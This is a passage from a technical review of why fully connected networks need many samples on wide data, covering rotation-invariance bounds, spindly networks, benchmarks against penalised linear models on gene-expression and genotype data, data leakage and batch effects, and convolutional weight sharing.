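for the L1 penalty, against the order of 20,000 for a rotation-invariant algorithm. Both figures leave out constants that depend on the noise and the accuracy required. Doubling the number of genes would add 7 to the first figure and 20,000 to the second.

A counting argument suggests that 100 is about the right size. There are about 3 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 10 genes from 20,000, or roughly 2¹²¹. A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of possibilities, so no method can reliably identify the 10 genes from fewer than about 121 such labels, even without noise.

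Ng also ran simulations with 100 training samples and up to 1,000 features, only one of them relevant. With the L1 penalty, the error stayed low however many useless features there were. With a squared penalty, the error rose quickly towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. The L1 penalty also gave lower error when three features were relevant, and when every feature mattered but each had half the weight of the one before.

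Li and colleagues point out a limitation of Ng's theorem. Ng chooses the hard task after fixing the algorithm, so a task that is hard for one way of training a network might be easy for another.

### The spindly network

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid closed this gap with tasks that are each hard for every rotation-invariant algorithm. Their table has p samples as rows and p features as columns. Every value is +1 or −1, and the rows are perpendicular to each other. The label is one of the columns. Before training, they flip the signs of randomly chosen rows along with their labels, so that the labels alone do not reveal the answer.

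One can rotate this table until each sample has a single non-zero value, in a column that no other sample uses. A rotation-invariant algorithm must do equally well on this version, where the training samples carry no information about the others. The best prediction for an unseen sample is then zero. After k training samples, the average squared error over the whole table is therefore at least

1 − k/p

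where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. With 100 samples and 20,000 features, this is 0.995. The minimum-norm linear fit in the previous section missed the same share of the signal, but this bound applies to fully connected networks of any depth. For normally distributed features, the paper proves a slightly weaker bound of (1 − k/p)², or 0.99 here.

A small change to a linear model avoids the problem. The *spindly* network replaces each weight wᵢ with a product of two trainable numbers, uᵢvᵢ, so each input reaches the output through its own chain of two links. It can represent the same linear functions as the original model, but gradient descent now changes each weight in proportion to the weight's current size as well as the gradient. Weights that have started to grow therefore grow faster.

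The chance correlations from the previous section illustrate the effect. Suppose the relevant gene has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, a typical noise gene has 0.1, and the strongest noise gene has 0.4. Early in training, ordinary gradient descent gives these genes weights in the ratio 5 : 1 : 4. In the spindly network, the weights instead grow exponentially at rates in that ratio. By the time the relevant gene's weight has grown 1,000-fold, the typical noise gene's weight has grown about 4-fold and the strongest one's about 250-fold. Stopping at that point suppresses most of the noise genes, though the strongest still add noise to the predictions.

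The paper cites an earlier result that the spindly network's expected error on a single noise-free feature is about log p / k, which is 0.1 for k = 100 samples and p = 20,000 features.

*Better by Default* (2024) describes RealMLP, a fully connected network for tabular data that multiplies each feature by its own trainable factor before the first layer. Each feature's effective weight is then a product of two trained numbers, as in the spindly network. The learning rate for these factors is six times that for the network's weights.

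### Can a network learn its way out?

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a case where a network does better than a linear model by learning which features matter. The features are random values of +1 and −1, and the label depends on whether two particular features have the same sign. Neither feature alone predicts the label, so a linear model cannot learn the task.

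A network so wide that its weights hardly move during training needs on the order of p² samples. Glasgow proved that an ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained together, needs only about p samples, times a power of log p. In the first phase of training, a few units happen to line up with the two relevant features and grow exponentially, and in the second phase these units dominate the network.

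For 20,000 features, learning features instead of keeping random ones reduces the requirement from the order of 400 million samples to the order of 20,000, apart from logarithmic factors. The requirement cannot fall much further, let alone to log p, because the network is still rotation-invariant, and Glasgow shows that such algorithms need on the order of p samples for this task.

### More samples than features

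The lower bounds above for linear tasks all become uninformative once n reaches p. Without label noise, ordinary linear regression then has only one perfect fit, the correct one. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) showed that when the labels are noisy, rotation invariant algorithms remain suboptimal even with p or more samples.

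In their setting, the label is one feature plus noise of variance σ², and the training set repeats p perpendicular samples m times with new noise, so n = mp. Any rotation-invariant algorithm has an error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

((p − 1)/p) · σ² / (σ² + m)

The cause is visible in ordinary regression, where noise gives each of the p weights a small error with variance σ²/n. These errors add up to pσ²/n, or σ²/m. A method that keeps the irrelevant weights near zero avoids almost all of this error. For a close relative of the spindly network, the paper proves an upper bound of essentially σ² log p / n.

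The difference is large even with the constants included. With 1,024 features, 100 repetitions (102,400 samples) and as much noise as signal, the lower bound on error is 0.0099 for rotation-invariant methods, and the upper bound for the other method is 0.0010 with 95% probability. In simulations of this kind, the sparse methods had errors well below their upper bound, while gradient descent and ridge regression only matched their lower bound.

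The sparse methods must stop early, however, because all the methods eventually reach the same fit, noise included. The spindly network passes close to the true weights on the way, whereas gradient descent on a plain linear model learns signal and noise at the same rate. The paper found that AdaGrad and Adam fit the noise before the signal, the opposite of the spindly network's bias. This suggests that breaking the symmetry with Adam would not help, but the analysis covers linear models, and whether it carries over to deep networks is an open question.

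Warmuth and colleagues also tested real images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained two versions of a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, one with a fully connected first layer and one with a spindly first layer. Both classified 85% of new images correctly. The researchers then added as many random noise pixels as there were real ones. The spindly version stayed at 85%, but the fully connected version fell to 71%, and its weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the real pixels.

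Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extended the theory to the logistic loss, the usual training error for yes-or-no labels. The noise here comes from the labels, since two patients may both have a 70% risk of relapse but only one relapses. If the training labels were the risks and n exceeded p, fitting them would recover the true weights exactly. With yes-or-no labels, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess error of at least a constant times (p − 1)/n, while a spindly network whose training is stopped early has an excess error on the order of s log p / n, where s is the number of relevant features.

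For 10 relevant features among 20,000, the ratio between the two is about 200, again ignoring constants. This ratio compares growth rates and does not predict how many samples anyone would need, because the constants in the proof are very loose. With ten equally strong features, the paper's sufficient condition for the upper bound is about 800,000 samples. The simulations agreed with the predicted rates, using up to 1,000 training samples per run in the main example.

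The lower bound assumes that n is at least of the order of p, which is true of few molecular datasets. It also assumes that the features vary equally in all directions, whereas in gene expression a few directions account for much of the variance. Ghosh and colleagues simulated unequal variances and still found a gap, but proving it for that case is an open problem.

### Uninformative features in ordinary tables

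In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared random forests and gradient boosting with networks trained from scratch. They used 45 real tabular datasets, with up to 10,000 training samples and about 400 random hyperparameter settings per dataset. The tree-based models performed better at every tuning budget. To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the data and measured how the performance gap changed.

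In one comparison of tree-based models and neural networks, gradient boosting performed almost as well after losing up to half of its features, starting with the least important, so many of the features were useless. Removing them narrowed the gap between the trees and a fully connected network with shortcut connections (a ResNet), and adding random features unrelated to the label widened it.

They then rotated the features at random. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, as the theory predicts, while the trees and a transformer lost accuracy. The ranking reversed, with the ResNet first, the transformer second and the trees last. The trees fell behind because they could no longer use the original columns.

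Rotation invariance was only part of the explanation. Smoothing the training labels, so that similar samples had similar labels, hurt the trees much more than the networks. This suggests that networks also have trouble learning irregular functions, a problem unrelated to the number of features.

Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded tables with fewer than ten samples per feature, so their ranking does not apply to wide data. It is also out of date for ordinary tables, since *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports leading results for a pretrained transformer on 51 such datasets, in a comparison that included boosted trees. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first model in that series, found that adding useless features reduced the accuracy of both the pretrained transformer and fully connected networks, while the accuracy of a gradient boosting model stayed roughly constant.

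### When the signal is not sparse

The case against rotation-invariant methods depends on the signal being sparse in the original columns. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the best achievable error for sparse logistic regression is proportional to s log(ep/s)/n, where e is about 2.718. This is noticeably smaller than s log p / n when s is large. For 20,000 features, the table compares s log(ep/s) with p, the corresponding figure for a rotation-invariant method.

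| Relevant features, s | s log(ep/s) | Advantage over p = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 230-fold |
| 100 | 630 | 32-fold |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 5-fold |
| 5,000 | 12,000 | 1.7-fold |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | none |

Many traits, such as height, belong near the bottom of the table. If 5,000 uncorrelated features contribute equally to a trait, each has a correlation of at most 0.014 with it. By the calculation in the previous section, it takes about 82,000 samples for the strongest chance correlation among 20,000 features to fall below 0.014. With fewer samples, a method that selects features will discard many real ones and keep some that are noise. When p exceeds n, the lasso can also keep at most n features, so with 100 patients it cannot represent a trait that depends on 5,000 genes.

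Ridge regression suits such traits better, and the lower-bound proof in the 2024 paper helps to explain why. A rotation-invariant algorithm has the same error on every rotated version of a task, so it cannot beat the best method for a task whose true weights are equally likely to point in any direction. That method is almost exactly ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. Ridge regression is therefore close to optimal when nothing is known about the direction of the weights, although the same result makes it a poor choice when only one gene is relevant. Even when it is close to optimal, ridge regression would miss nearly all of the signal with 100 patients and 20,000 uncorrelated genes.

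Correlated genes can also favour rotation-invariant methods. Warmuth and colleagues give a simple counterexample to their own bound, in which the relevant feature has twice the scale of the others. That feature is then the direction of greatest variance, so a method that uses only this direction finds it immediately. The method is rotation-invariant because the direction of greatest variance rotates with the data. Groups of correlated genes create directions of high variance, as in the rat liver data, and a label that follows one of them depends on hundreds of genes but on very few directions.

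The lasso has difficulty with the same data. Zou, in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net*, lists highly correlated features, and far more features than samples, as situations where it may do badly. The elastic net was developed to address both. It combines a squared penalty, which is rotation-invariant, with an absolute penalty, which is not. Researchers usually set the balance between them by cross-validation, so the elastic net can be closer to ridge regression for one label and to the lasso for another. A fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent has no equivalent of the absolute penalty unless someone adds one.

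## Do deep networks predict worse than simple models on molecular data?

Fully connected networks trained from scratch usually predict worse than penalised linear models when a molecular dataset has fewer than a few hundred samples. With several hundred to a few thousand samples, the two tend to predict about equally well, and on larger datasets networks sometimes predict slightly better. These differences depend a lot on how much effort researchers put into each model and how they split the data, and some published comparisons are too flawed to use as evidence.

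### Gene expression

The largest gap comes from a very small dataset. In *Comparing statistical learning methods for complex trait prediction from gene expression*, Klimkowski Arango and Morgante (2025) used gene expression to predict how well about 200 inbred lines of fruit flies survive starvation. They had data on 11,338 genes in females and 13,575 in males. In each of 25 random splits, they trained ten methods on 90% of the lines and tested them on the other 20 or so. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured values.

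In females, the best method was a Bayesian linear model that lets most genes have no effect, with a correlation of 0.50, while the network reached 0.06. In males, ridge regression and a close relative of GBLUP tied at 0.46, and the network reached 0.14. The network's standard errors were 0.05 and 0.08, so neither of its correlations is clearly different from zero.

Simple models can also fail with so few fly lines. On a second trait, the flies' response to a sudden disturbance, the lasso set every weight to zero in 23 of the 25 splits for females, and the best method reached only 0.18.

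The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, so it had about 11 million first-layer weights for 178 training lines. The researchers left the other settings at the software's defaults and caution that tuning might improve the results. The network's poor performance therefore doesn't show how well a carefully tuned one would predict.

Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling*, tuned every model, including the networks, by cross-validation on 60% of the samples and tested on the other 40%. Their hardest task was to assign 916 breast tumours to five subtypes from the expression of 13,896 genes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty reached 92.3%, the same model with a squared penalty 90.7%, and the network 87.4%.

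This label suits the L1 penalty particularly well because the signal is sparse by construction. Doctors assign the subtypes with PAM50, a classifier that uses the expression of only 50 genes. The L1 model kept 390 non-zero weights, while the network trained about 278,000 weights on some 550 tumours.

On the other four tasks, the network was within one percentage point of the L1 model. One task was to tell 33 types of tumour apart. The other three were to tell cancer from healthy tissue, and every model scored at least 98.5% on them, so they are too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. In one of these three, about 90% of all genes differed measurably between the classes, and models trained on only the 100 genes ranked least important still reached the best accuracy.

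A broader benchmark also favours linear models, though less clearly. *The ability to classify patients based on gene-expression data varies by algorithm* (Piccolo, Mecham and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 algorithms on 50 datasets, with 143 labels to predict in total. With default settings, a penalised logistic regression had the best average rank by AUROC and a neural network the second best. However, the regression ranked in the bottom quarter for 7 of the 143 labels, and the network for 4. After tuning, the four algorithms with the highest median AUROC were three penalised linear models and an ensemble of trees.

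In *Standard machine learning approaches outperform deep representation learning on phenotype prediction*, Smith, Walsh and colleagues (2020) compared models on 24 classification tasks, most with a few hundred samples. Random forests were best on 13 tasks and logistic regression with a squared penalty on 9, but logistic regression performed more consistently and better on average. The deep networks only compressed the expression data before another model made the prediction, so the study did not directly test ordinary networks.

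### The sample size at which networks catch up

Hanczar, Bourgeais and Zehraoui (2022) measured how the ranking of models changes with the number of training samples in *Assessment of deep learning and transfer learning for cancer prediction*. They trained about 93,000 networks on 22 cancer prediction tasks. Their largest dataset combined 16,709 public microarray samples, each with 54,675 expression measurements. The main task was to tell cancerous from normal samples.

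With all 13,000 training samples, the network classified 96.2% of the test samples correctly. The next best model was a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin, at 94.8%. The lasso reached 93.8%. The researchers then repeated the comparison with smaller training sets:

- Below 300 samples, the network was worse than the other methods.
- Between 300 and 3,000, it was about level with them.
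- Above 3,000, it was the best method, and its lead grew with every increase in sample size.

The network had caught up by 3,000 samples, when this table still had 18 times more features than samples. That fits the earlier analysis of correlated genes, since cancer changes the expression of thousands of genes together.

The figure of 3,000 is not a general threshold, however. With roughly 5,900 training samples, Bontonou and colleagues' network still scored below the L1 model at telling 33 tumour types apart (94.3% against 95.0%). On a second dataset with 5,000 training samples, nearly every method Hanczar and colleagues tested reached about 98% or 99%, which left the network little room to do better.

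The figure of 300 may also be too low. Hanczar and colleagues chose the network's settings by trying more than 10,000 random combinations on the full training set, and they probably reused those settings for the smaller training sets. A research group with only 300 patients could not tune its network that well.

### Genotypes

Plant breeders have seen little benefit from networks. *A comparison of classical and machine learning-based phenotype prediction methods* compares 12 methods on simulated data and three plant species. On the real traits, the elastic net predicted best three times, and random forests and support vector regression twice each. The networks were competitive on some traits but never the best.

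Alagarasan, Jighly and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary structure constrains genomic prediction accuracy more than model complexity in mango*, predicted five traits, including fruit weight, from the DNA of 225 mango trees. They compared linear models with random forests and with a network that uses attention to combine information from genetically similar trees. All the main kinds of model reached about the same accuracy. When they combined the models' predictions, the more complex models added little or made the combination worse.

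The boars described earlier are a more promising case, with 15,711 animals in the sire line. Onabanjo and colleagues trained both models on boars born up to 2021 and predicted the feed efficiency of boars born in 2022 and 2023, which is how a breeder would use the model. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.381 with the measured values, and the linear model's had 0.366. By the paper's formula, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so the network's lead is small. Both models predicted the same animals, though, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those errors suggest.

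The network also had an advantage unrelated to its architecture, because its score comes from averaging the predictions of 50 networks, each trained on a different random part of the data, while the researchers fitted the linear model only once. Averaging cancels some of the random error in single networks. The networks picked up some *non-additive* effects, where the effect of one variant depends on another or is not proportional to the number of copies, but this did not significantly improve their predictions.

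The best evidence for networks on human genotypes comes from psychiatry. Cobuccio, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction*, studied 137,251 people in Denmark, 88,831 of whom had at least one of five disorders. Using about 230,000 SNPs, they compared a linear model with a network in which each unit takes input from only a short stretch of the genome. They trained both models on a first wave of participants.

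On held-out people from the same wave, the linear model scored slightly higher for all five disorders, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.61, not far above chance. On a second wave of participants, the network had a higher AUROC than the linear model, by 0.036 for ADHD, 0.024 for autism and 0.020 for depression. The linear model's AUROC fell by 0.05 for ADHD and 0.04 for depression from the first wave to the second, while the network's did not fall significantly for any disorder.

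Cobuccio and colleagues conclude that the linear model had overfitted. It may instead have learned quirks of the first wave's genotyping chip, since the second wave used a different one. The network generalized better to new data for three of the five disorders. Adding the network's score to the linear model's did not improve predictions, which suggests that the two models had learned mostly the same thing.

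The table lists the comparisons that report scores for both kinds of model.

| Task | Samples | Features | How the researchers tested | Network | Best other model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation resistance, female flies | 198 lines | 11,338 genes | 25 random 90/10 splits | 0.06 | 0.50 | Klimkowski Arango and Morgante |
| Starvation resistance, male flies | 198 lines | 13,575 genes | 25 random 90/10 splits | 0.14 | 0.46 | Klimkowski Arango and Morgante |
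| Breast cancer subtype | 916 | 13,896 genes | random 60/40 split | 87.4% | 92.3% | Bontonou and colleagues |
| 33 tumour types | 9,853 | 15,401 genes | random 60/40 split | 94.3% | 95.0% | Bontonou and colleagues |
| Cancer or normal, microarrays | 16,709 | 54,675 measurements | 3,709 held-out samples | 96.2% | 94.8% | Hanczar and colleagues |
| Feed efficiency, sire-line boars | 15,711 | 36,313 SNPs | younger animals | 0.381 | 0.366 | Onabanjo and colleagues |

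The scores for flies and boars are correlations. Bontonou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, and Hanczar and colleagues report plain accuracy.

### A benchmark that points the other way

Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Machine and Deep Learning Across Diverse Tabular Datasets*, ran 20 models on 111 tables and concluded that deep learning is more likely to outperform other methods when a table has few rows and many columns. This seems to contradict most of the results above, but their tables are not wide in the sense used here. The widest has 267 columns, and the median table has about 13 columns and 4,720 rows. A trend between 10 and 100 columns is weak evidence of what happens between 100 and 20,000.

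The analysis behind this conclusion also used different baselines. It compared deep learning with ensembles of trees and left out linear models. On a small tabular dataset, a network can predict better than the tree ensembles but worse than a penalised regression.

The evidence that sample size affects whether deep learning wins is weak. In Shmuel and colleagues' comparison, deep learning won on 37 of the 111 tables (33%) and on 15 of the 36 tables with fewer than 1,000 rows (42%). When they fitted a model to predict which side would win, neither the number of rows nor the ratio of rows to columns was statistically significant. They also cut ten large tables down to 1,000 rows each, and tree ensembles won on eight of the ten both before and after the cut.

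### Choosing features before splitting the data

Some comparisons go wrong because information about the test samples leaks into training. A researcher might pick the genes that best separate two classes in the whole dataset, and then cross-validate a model on only those genes. The test patients' data were then used to choose the genes, even though the cross-validation looks proper. Ambroise and McLachlan described the problem in 2002. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls it the most severe form of this bias and lists several later publications that still had it.

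The effect can be large even in pure noise, such as a dataset of 100 patients, 50 from each class, with 20,000 genes unrelated to the class.

1. Calculate each gene's correlation with the class over all 100 patients, and keep the ten strongest. By chance, their correlations will average about 0.36 in size.
2. Give each patient a score by adding up the ten standardised genes, with a minus sign for the genes that are lower in the second class.
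3. Cross-validate this score. The held-out patients contributed to the correlations in step 1, so the ten genes separate them as well.

A gene with a correlation of 0.36 has class averages that lie 0.72 apart. Over ten genes, the average scores of the classes are therefore 7.2 apart, and the standard deviation within a class is √(10 × (1 − 0.36²)) ≈ 2.95. These two figures determine the AUROC:

AUROC ≈ Φ(7.2 / (2.95 × √2)) ≈ 0.96

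where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true value is 0.5, since the genes are noise. If the researcher picks the ten genes again within each training part, without looking at the held-out patients, the estimate falls back to about 0.5.

In the mango study, Alagarasan and colleagues used a random forest to select 10,000 of 360,138 SNPs for each trait. They trained it on all 225 trees before cross-validating, so the held-out trees influenced the selection. They acknowledge that this may "slightly inflate" the accuracy, but the inflation could be large. If the SNPs were independent and unrelated to the trait, selecting the 10,000 most strongly correlated with it across all 225 trees would let a linear model predict the held-out trees almost perfectly. The true inflation is probably smaller, because a random forest ranks SNPs less sharply than correlation does and real SNPs overlap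 in what they measure, but nothing in the design ensures that it is slight.

The researchers argue that the comparison between models is still unbiased because they evaluated them all with fully nested cross-validation, which kept the test trees out of every later step of training. But they selected the SNPs before cross-validation, so the test trees had already influenced every model's inputs. This kind of selection favours SNPs that each correlate with the trait on their own, the pattern linear models use best. The leak could therefore help explain why the complex models seemed to add nothing.

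### Tuning on a handful of samples

Suppose a researcher has 20 validation patients, half from each class, and tries 50 network settings, none of which does better than guessing. Each setting will classify 10 of the 20 patients correctly on average. If the settings make independent errors, the best of the 50 will get about 15 right, so reporting only that result would suggest an accuracy of 75% when the true accuracy is 50%. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examined this problem on real microarray data with ten kinds of classifier, and found that reporting only the best one drastically lowered the estimated error.

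The remedy is *nested* cross-validation, in which the researcher chooses all settings inside the training part and uses the test part only once, for the final score. The score is then fair, but a researcher with a small validation set will still often pick a poor setting, and this hurts networks more than linear models. Hanczar and colleagues varied nine settings for their networks, including the number of layers and the learning rate, whereas the lasso has one main setting, the strength of its penalty. With two of the three training methods they tried, a badly chosen learning rate could make the network fail completely.

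Tuning may also explain the main result in favour of networks on small gene-expression datasets. *Architectures and accuracy of artificial neural network for disease classification* (Yu, Samuels and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with five classical methods on 37 datasets of gene expression and metabolites. Fully connected networks, most with one hidden layer, had the best average score. However, the researchers had first run six network designs on the same 37 datasets. For each group of datasets, they entered the design that had won most often in the comparison with classical methods, so the networks' scores are partly due to luck.

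The ranking also depended on the score. The random forest came second of the seven methods by accuracy but sixth by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that cast doubt on whether deep learning suits metagenomic classification, which uses sequences from whole communities of microbes.

Unequal effort can bias a comparison in either direction. The fly study compared tuned linear models with an untuned network, which favours the linear models. Bias towards deep networks is also common. Cobuccio and colleagues note that many published deep-learning studies of psychiatric disorders suffer from overfitting, unfair comparisons or data leakage.

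### Batch effects and related samples

A *batch effect* is a systematic difference between groups of samples caused by how laboratories processed them, for example on different machines, with different chemical kits or on different dates. Batch effects are harmless to a comparison if they are spread evenly over the classes. But if most of the cancer samples come from one laboratory and most of the healthy ones from another, a model can score well by recognising the laboratory. It will then fail on samples from a third laboratory. A random split of the original data will not reveal this, because samples from both laboratories appear in both the training and test sets.

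This may partly explain several of the results above. Two of the datasets that Bontonou and colleagues used for distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue took their tumours from cancer projects and much of their healthy tissue from a separate project on healthy donors. The same software processed all the samples, but this does not remove differences in how the projects collected and stored the tissue. Those differences might be one reason why 90% of the genes differed between the classes.

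The microarray dataset of Hanczar and colleagues combines many separate experiments, and they split it at random, keeping the class proportions equal. Samples from one experiment can therefore be in both the training and the test set. A flexible model could exploit this, so part of the network's lead above 3,000 samples may come from recognising experiments. The researchers did not test this directly, but they did show that high accuracy on one kind of sample may not carry over to another. A network trained on patient samples correctly classified 94.8% of other patients but only 59% of *cell lines*, which are cells grown in the laboratory.

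A better test holds out a whole hospital, study or wave of participants. The psychiatric study held out its second wave, and the network, which had tied in the first wave, took the lead in the second.

Related samples on both sides of a split also inflate the score, as described earlier for siblings and twins. This may have happened in the mango study, which split the trees at random. Its models tended to predict a trait more accurately when closely related trees had similar values for it (a correlation of about 0.71), so they will probably be less accurate for trees from other families.

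### The cancer microbiome

The best-known failure of this kind involves a microbial abundance table, in which each column counts the sequences from one type of microbe. In 2020, Poore and colleagues searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, for microbial DNA and RNA. They reported that each of 33 cancer types had its own mixture of microbes and that their models could tell the cancers apart almost perfectly. They also found microbial DNA in patients' blood and suggested that it could be used in a new diagnostic test.

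Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, re-analysed the data and found two basic errors. The first was that the original analysis had misidentified millions of human sequences as bacterial, because of errors in the genome database and the methods that used it.

The second error was more relevant to machine learning. The original researchers had transformed the raw counts before training, which created an artificial signature of each cancer type, even in the columns for microbes with no sequences.

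For example, suppose a microbe is absent from every sample, so its column contains only zeros. Suppose also that the transformation shifts each value by an amount that depends on the laboratory and the number of sequences it read, both of which differ between cancer types. The zeros of one cancer might become 1.2 and those of another 1.7. A single decision tree could then separate the two cancers perfectly, using a microbe that was never detected. Cross-validation on the transformed table cannot detect the error, because the test samples carry the same artificial values, but checking the raw counts can.

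Gihawi and colleagues concluded that most of the microbes in the original report were not in the samples, and that the error probably affected more than a dozen follow-up studies. Poore and colleagues defended their work in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), pointing out that another group had confirmed their conclusions in independent samples. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) then extended the re-analysis to all 5,734 whole genomes in the collection, from 25 types of cancer, and supported the criticism.

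The journal retracted the 2020 paper in 2024. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (2026) attributes the errors to contamination, incomplete removal of human sequences and faulty correction of batch effects. Researchers normally correct for batch effects to prevent such errors.

Later studies that reused the data inherited its errors. In 2022, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin used the microbial counts to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. After the original paper was retracted, they repeated their analysis with an updated method, could not reproduce their results, and retracted their paper too (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

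## When does weight sharing reduce the number of samples needed?

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the input, so it has far fewer weights to learn than a fully connected layer. This cuts the number of samples needed more than a hundredfold on some tasks, but on others it doesn't help or makes the task impossible to learn. The outcome depends on whether features that matter together are neighbours (*locality*) and whether a pattern means the same wherever it occurs (*translation invariance*).

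### How a convolutional layer works

The weights of a convolutional layer form *filters*. Suppose the input is a row of 20,000 numbers and a filter has width 9.

1. The layer multiplies inputs 1 to 9 by the filter's nine weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a non-linear function. This gives the filter's first output.
2. The filter moves one place along, and the layer repeats the calculation on inputs 2 to 10 with the same nine weights.
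3. This continues to the end of the row, which gives 19,992 outputs.

An output is high where the nine inputs resemble the filter's weights, so each filter detects one short pattern. A layer of 32 such filters has 32 × (9 + 1) = 320 weights, counting the biases, while the fully connected layer of 128 units described earlier has 2.56 million for the same input. If each position holds several numbers, a filter has a separate weight for each number at each position it covers. Networks for DNA usually encode each letter as four numbers, so 32 filters of width 9 have 32 × (9 × 4 + 1) = 1,184 weights.

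*Pooling* shortens the output by replacing groups of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. *Global* pooling reduces each filter's 19,992 outputs to a single number. If a pattern moves along the input, the filter's outputs move with it but their maximum stays the same, so the network's prediction doesn't depend on the pattern's position. Pooling also keeps the network small. Without it, the 32 filters would pass on about 640,000 values, and a fully connected layer of 128 units after them would have 82 million weights.

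### Locality without weight sharing

Convolution restricts each unit to a short window and uses the same weights for every window. A *locally connected network* keeps the short windows but gives each one its own weights. The network in the previous section that predicted psychiatric disorders from Danish genotypes had local windows of this kind. Comparing the two designs separates the effect of weight sharing from that of locality.

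A locally connected layer with 32 units for each of the 19,992 windows has 6.4 million weights, more than the fully connected layer, so locality alone does not make a network small. But here too, the number of weights does not reliably predict how well a network generalizes. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The convolutional networks classified new photographs better than the fully connected ones, whatever the number of weights.

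A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional network can. Li and colleagues point out that training could set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal across positions. In practice, gradient descent on a limited number of samples doesn't find that solution, so any theory of why convolutional networks need fewer samples has to take the training method into account.

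### A signal that can appear in any patch

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task for which all three kinds of network need different numbers of samples. The input is k patches of d numbers each. In every sample, one randomly chosen patch contains the signal, which is a fixed pattern of d numbers or the same pattern with all its signs reversed. The label is + for the original pattern and − for the reversed one. Every number in the input also has random noise with variance σ² added to it.

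Each of the three networks has k hidden units. A unit covers the whole input in the fully connected network and one patch in the other two. Each unit applies a threshold that sets small values to zero, and the network sums the results.

| Network | Weights | Samples needed, on the order of | With k = 20 and d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | d | k + d | 30 |
| Locally connected | kd | at least kd | 200 |
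| Fully connected | k²d | at least k²d | 4,000 |

The three sample figures leave out constants, logarithms and a factor of the noise variance. The two lower bounds hold for any training method with the same symmetry as the network, which is rotation invariance for the fully connected network. The figure for the convolutional network comes from a version of gradient descent that provably reaches a low error. Lahoti and colleagues also prove that a locally connected network can learn the task from about k(k + d) samples, or 600 in the example.

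Estimating a pattern of d numbers from noisy examples takes on the order of d samples. The convolutional network estimates only one pattern, and every sample helps, wherever the signal lies. (The extra k in k + d comes from the analysis of gradient descent, and may result from using a fast training method.) The locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Only one sample in k has the signal in a given patch, so this network needs k times as many samples.

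The fully connected network has no built-in patches, so for each of the k places where the signal can appear, it has to find the pattern among all kd inputs. This takes on the order of kd samples with the signal in that place. Learning the pattern in one place barely helps with the others, so the total is on the order of k × kd samples.

The proof for the convolutional network also shows how training finds the signal. The first step of gradient descent turns the filter weakly towards the signal. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the filter and the signal is then on the order of √((k + d)/kd) ≈ 0.39. This is enough for the threshold to remove the patches that contain only noise, so the second step averages almost only signal and brings the filter close to the true pattern.

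The numbers in the table show how the requirements grow, and are not predictions for a real network. With 40 patches instead of 20, the figures in the last column become 50, 400 and 16,000. The theorems assume that k and d are large and that σ is at most about 1/√k. At that noise level, σ² is 0.05 for 20 patches, and the figures in the table shrink to 1.5, 10 and 200 before constants. The formal bounds for the two networks without weight sharing also include a floor of 40 × k samples, which is 800 for 20 patches.

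### Larger gaps on other tasks

Li and colleagues had earlier proved a bigger gap on a different task, where the features are independent normal values and the label is whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second half. With p features, a fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of p² samples, while a suitable convolutional network needs a number that does not grow with p. The gap also appeared in experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the label was whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second.

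In a related result, the label is a number, a sum of all the squared features with an unknown coefficient for each. The bound for this task has no hidden constants. To bring the squared error down to a tenth of the average squared label, any rotation-invariant method needs at least

0.9 × p(p + 3)/2 − 1

samples. With 200 features, this is 18,269, while a convolutional network needs at most 200. The reason is that a rotated version of the label contains products of different features as well as squares, and 200 features have about 20,000 such terms. The convolutional network squares each feature separately, so it has only 200 coefficients to learn.

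Lahoti and colleagues object that tasks like the first one do not resemble images, because they contain no local pattern that can move. They are right, and the sum of squares has no such pattern either. The network gains by processing every feature separately and in the same way. It would do just as well if someone rearranged the features within each half, so the result is not evidence that a convolutional network would find short patterns in a real table.

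### An exact speed-up, and how correlation erodes it

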